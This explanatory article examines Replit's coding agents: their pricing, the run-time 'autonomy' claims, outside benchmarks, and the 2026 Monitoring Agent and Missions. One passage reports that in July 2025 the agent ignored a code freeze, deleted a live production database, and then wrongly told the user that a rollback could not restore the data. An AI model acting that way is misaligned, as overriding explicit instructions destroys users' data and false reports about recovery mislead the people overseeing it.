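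Core includes $20 in monthly credits, which would last two hours at Catasta's 2025 rate. Missions runs within a budget the user sets, and customers can cap what they spend beyond their credits. Once spending reaches that cap, Replit blocks usage-based services, including publishing, until the next billing cycle or until the customer raises the limit. A small business such as a salon that sets a low cap to control the agent may therefore risk taking its booking page offline.

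Customers also still pay for failed work. Replit's *Billing and refunds* rules out refunds for AI usage because Replit has already used the computation, though customers can contact support about charges made in error. The complaint has continued with Agent 4, the successor to Agent 3. In *Where is the refund policy for bugs the agent creates*, a customer blames Agent 4 for three days with a blank white screen. They had paid for the repair and wanted compensation, and Replit referred them to the billing page.

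## What Replit's autonomy claims mean and how they hold up

Replit charges customers for the time the agent spends working, and when it launched Agent 3 it also presented that time as its measure of progress. In a press release of 10 September 2025, Replit (2025) said the first agent could work without user input for 2 minutes, the second for up to 20 and Agent 3 for up to 200. It therefore called Agent 3 "ten times more autonomous than previous versions", which must mean the second version, since 200 minutes is a hundred times the first agent's limit.

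Replit's 200-minute figure lost its qualifications as it spread. *Agent 3 Launch* (2025), Replit's changelog entry, gives 200 minutes as the upper limit for a run, "with Live Monitoring". *Replit Agent 3 is here*, Sharma's post on the product-launch site Product Hunt, describes runs of 200 minutes or more, "eliminating the need for manual oversight".

Masad went further in his own announcement, which TestingCatalog reproduces, calling Agent 3 the "Full Self-Driving" moment of software, after Tesla's driver-assistance system. Mastra, whose framework Agent 3 uses to build other agents, credits Agent 3 with a "90% autonomy success rate", citing a November 2025 talk by Replit's chief technology officer, Luis Héctor Chávez.

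Mastra does not define that rate. It could be the share of runs that finish without a question to the user, the share of detected faults that the agent repairs, or the share of apps that work. These measures are very different, and an agent could score 100% on the first without ever building a working app.

### Why run time is a weak measure

Catasta had given a lower figure for the second version a few months earlier. According to ZenML's *Autonomous Coding Agent Evolution*, a summary of his onstage conversation in spring 2025, v2 regularly did 10 to 15 minutes of continuous, productive work, and he hoped the third version would reach about an hour. The 10 to 15 minutes was apparently typical, while the 20 minutes was a maximum. The difference suggests that a typical run of Agent 3 was also well short of 200 minutes, since Replit's press release gave only the maximum.

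The same conversation shows that some of the extra minutes came from higher latency. Replit had accepted "almost one order of magnitude" more latency in v2, so users waited nearly ten times as long. Catasta presented the longer wait as worthwhile for better results. The September press release described a tenfold increase in run time between the same two versions as an increase in autonomy.

Some of the increase in run time was useful, since it went on browser testing that customers had previously done themselves. But slow testing and failed attempts also lengthen a run without getting more of the app built. The agent that took about 171 actions over a day without fixing a flickering page ran longer with each one.

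Marketing AI Institute describes Replit's measure as how long the agent can operate "without getting stuck". That would be more informative than running time alone, because an agent can keep editing files for three hours after its first mistake. But someone would have to define "stuck" and count how often it happened.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has a measure that avoids this problem. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, records whether a model succeeds at the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time a task takes a person. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the model itself takes.

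In early 2025 METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the main model in Agent v2, at around 50 minutes, meaning that it was expected to complete half the tasks that take a person that long. This doesn't conflict with Replit's 10 to 15 minutes for v2, which is how long the agent runs on its own. Agent 3's 200 minutes can't be converted into a time horizon, because in that time the agent might build a booking system that would take a developer a week, or a contact form that would take half an hour and doesn't save its messages.

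### Who takes the technical decisions

Catasta stopped defining autonomy by run time about two months after the launch. In *The Three Pillars of Autonomy*, Catasta (2025) warned that run time was becoming a "vanity metric" and a "badge of honor" among companies that build agents. He defined an agent as autonomous if it makes all the technical decisions about how to build what the user asks for, however long that takes. By this definition, an agent is fully autonomous if the salon owner asks for a larger "Book now" button and it makes the change correctly in 20 seconds. A run lasts for hours only if the request is broad.

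He still wanted to maximise what he called the "reducible runtime", the time during which the user has no technical decisions to make. But he wanted the next version to split work among several agents running at once, because people dislike writing a long request, going to lunch and hoping it is finished when they get back. If four agents can finish a 200-minute job in an hour, the customer is better off, but the measured run time falls by more than two thirds.

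He explained the definition by comparing two kinds of car. A Tesla using Full Self-Driving still needs a licensed driver at the wheel, who may do nothing 99% of the time but has to handle the rare events the system can't. He thought most coding agents similarly need a user who understands software. Replit wanted to offer the equivalent of a Waymo robotaxi, where the passenger sits in the back, needs no licence and has no access to the steering wheel.

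Catasta's comparison conflicts with Masad's slogan. Catasta uses Full Self-Driving as his example of supervised autonomy, the kind that, in his comparison, Replit's customers can't use safely because they have no licence. Masad presumably meant the phrase more loosely, but the two executives used driving to make opposite points about the same product, and the launch announcement used Masad's version.

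Catasta's definition of autonomy is better than one based on run time, and Agent 3 partly meets it. The agent chose the database, the packages and the structure of the code, and it decided when to test. But the 2024 agent already made most of those choices, and Replit advised its users to let it pick the programming language. Agent 3 mainly added the ability to check its own decisions. That is a real advance, but the definition gives no way to measure whether it made the agent "ten times" more autonomous.

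Customers also still had to guide Agent 3 in some ways. It could need their help with a login, and Replit soon asked them to choose an autonomy level. Some customers who had trouble with the agent rolled back its work or had ChatGPT check their requests. Customers who have to do these things are more involved than Catasta wanted.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents on the market, uses a five-level scale of autonomy based on the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The scale does not take run time into account. At the fourth level the agent involves the user only when something blocks it, and at the fifth the user can only watch. Agent 3 on its Max setting seems to fit the fourth level, since it could ask for help at a login and the user could stop it. The Waymo passenger is nearer the fifth. The *Index* adds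 that more autonomy is not necessarily better.

A serious failure two months before Agent 3 shows why. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an app with Replit Agent and posting about his progress. He had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. It ran a command anyway that wiped the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then called this a catastrophic failure and attributed it to "panic" over empty query results. A model generated that explanation after the event, so it is poor evidence of the cause. The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback would not recover the data, but he tried one and it worked. Masad apologised, promised a refund and said Replit was introducing separate development and production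 databases, so that the agent could build on one while customers' real data stayed in the other. Replit also worked on making it easier to restore backups and on a planning mode in which the agent can't change the code.

Separating the databases was the most important of these changes because it limits the damage even when the model doesn't follow an instruction. Lemkin's clear instructions had not been enough, even though he is an experienced software investor and was watching closely. A hair salon's booking page is likely to get less supervision.

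### What outside tests found

The fair way to test an agent's autonomy is to give it one request, leave it alone and examine what it delivers. AfterQuery's App-Bench did this in December 2025, when Agent 3 was current, and Replit delivered about a third of the required features. Two other studies used a similar procedure but examined different qualities of the result.

Ortiz, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *From Prompt to Product*, asked members of the public to judge apps from Replit and two competitors, Bolt and Google's Firebase Studio. The researchers wrote 96 requests in fields such as healthcare, law and education, and had each product build one app per request on its default settings, with no corrections. They generated the Replit apps around 28 September 2025, less than three weeks after Agent 3 launched. They don't name the version, but it was presumably Agent 3.

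Each rater tried two apps separately, performing the same task in both, such as adding a 9 a.m. medicine to a reminder list. The rater scored each app from 1 to 5 for clarity and ease of use, then compared the two side by side. Filtering out careless responses left 205 raters and 1,071 comparisons in which both apps had loaded.

Replit came last in the comparisons. It won 26.0% of them on ease of use, 22.7% on trust, and 28.9% on each of two questions about appearance, an average of 26.6%. Firebase Studio won between 41% and 46%, depending on the question, and Bolt between 29% and 37%. The gap was smaller than these win rates suggest because raters often declared ties. In the study's statistical model, Replit had a 46% to 47% chance of beating an average opponent.

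In the separate scores, by contrast, Replit ranked highest for clarity (3.96) and ease of use (3.85) after adjusting for harsh raters and difficult requests. Bolt was so close behind (3.95 and 3.81) that the difference could easily be chance. Ortiz and colleagues trust the side-by-side results more because they conclude that people find it hard to rate an app with nothing to compare it to. That seems reasonable, but the two stages also used different sets of apps. An app that loaded could get a separate score even if its rival failed to load, while the comparisons excluded such pairs.

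Two features of the study probably hurt Replit. The researchers moved every app to Quome Cloud, a hosting service, although Replit's agent builds apps to run on Replit. An automatic check there found that 75% of the Replit apps loaded, compared with 84% for Firebase Studio and 65% for Bolt. The move may have caused some of the failures. Quome also employs most of the researchers, paid for the study and appears to have its own app generator, though the study doesn't rank it.

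In a few cases, Replit's agent stopped to ask for an API key and gave instructions for getting one, which the researchers followed. A salon owner could probably do the same, but it is a technical chore, which doesn't fit the comparison to a hands-off Waymo ride.

The raters could judge only what they saw on the screen. *Comparing the Quality of Code Generated by Vibe Coding Tools* (da Mota, 2026) examined the code, which contains most of the agent's technical decisions. Da Mota gave Replit, Lovable and v0 the same request for an app in which visitors to a nature park report wildlife sightings on a map. Each product built the app three times on a free account between 6 and 21 May 2026, with no corrections. The platforms don't publish version numbers, so the version of Replit Agent tested is unknown.

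SonarQube, a program that inspects code without running it, then looked for faults and bad habits. The table gives averages per app.

| | Replit | v0 | Lovable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 16,137 | 9,194 | 5,694 |
| Issues found | 154 | 85 | 130 |
| Issues per 1,000 lines | 9.6 | 9.2 | 22.8 |
| Duplicated lines | about 60% | 7% or less | 0% |
| Estimated time to fix | 9.4 hours | 5.2 hours | 21.0 hours |

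Replit's code was about as clean per line as v0's, but there was far more of it. Replit had the largest share of issues that SonarQube rates "major" (46%), but was the only product with none rated "critical". SonarQube also marked 30 places for a security check across Replit's three apps, compared with 10 for v0 and 6 for Lovable.

The duplication is the most worrying result for someone who can't read code. If the rule that a salon closes on Sundays appears in two places, the agent may later change one and miss the other. But SonarQube counts repeated lines even when they cause no trouble, and da Mota cites earlier research in which developers fixed only about 13% of the issues SonarQube reported. The study also didn't check whether the apps worked. Nine apps from one request are enough to show a large difference in code volume, but little else.

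ViBench, the benchmark that Replit staff helped write, comes closer to what a customer means by "it works" than run time or code quality does, because an app passes only if it does everything in its test plan. But ViBench ranks language models, so it doesn't show what Replit's tools and self-testing add. Its scores rose during 2026, which suggests that the 2025 results became outdated quickly. An agent running on one of the newer models would probably do much better than Agent 3 did in App-Bench.

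Information about safety is scarcer. Staufer and colleagues considered Replit Agent among 95 products for the AI Agent Index, but it does not appear to be one of the 30 they documented, and none of their findings mentions it. They excluded agents that only write code. That distinction is narrow, since they included Claude Code because it can do general tasks through code, and Agent 3 could build Slack bots and scheduled automations. The omission isn't evidence that Replit Agent is safe or unsafe, but it means customers can't look up its safeguards and outside testing in the Index. An entry might not have told them much, because the researchers found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents.

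### Larger claims in 2026

Catasta planned for the version after Agent 3 to split a job into parts itself and run them in parallel. Other products already let users start several agents at once, but users had to divide the work themselves and resolve merge conflicts, which occur when two agents change the same code in incompatible ways. Catasta pointed out that his customers don't know what a merge conflict is. He hoped to avoid most conflicts by choosing parts that don't overlap, but conceded that some would remain.

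Agent 4 followed in 2026, and Replit's claims have since moved beyond building apps. In October it introduced the Monitoring Agent, which looks for problems in running apps and deploys its own fixes. This is a logical step by Catasta's definition, because a salon owner can't judge a repair to the booking code and might not notice the fault until customers complained. But it also lets an agent change software while customers are using it. Separate databases protect live records from experiments during development, but they don't stop a faulty fix from reaching the live app and double-booking customers.

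Missions, which Replit announced in November, coordinates many agents on one large project. Replit's example is a build that took two days and cost $3,000. Two full days is 2,880 minutes, more than 14 times the limit Replit advertised for Agent 3. The price is a better measure of the amount of work than the duration. At the $10 an hour that Catasta quoted in 2025, one agent running for 48 hours would cost $480, so $3,000 would pay for about six agents working the whole time. Replit's prices and models have changed since then, so the actual number of agents could be quite different.

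Replit chose this one example, so it can't show how often such projects succeed or how much repair they need afterwards. No outside group appears to have tested Missions or the Monitoring Agent. The closest test of Agent 4 is da Mota's study, which may have used it but didn't run the apps. Customers also have more to lose now. A failed Agent 3 request usually wasted a few dollars, and a salon owner could find the problem by trying to book a haircut. Someone who commissions a $3,000 system still can't read the code and has far more to check.
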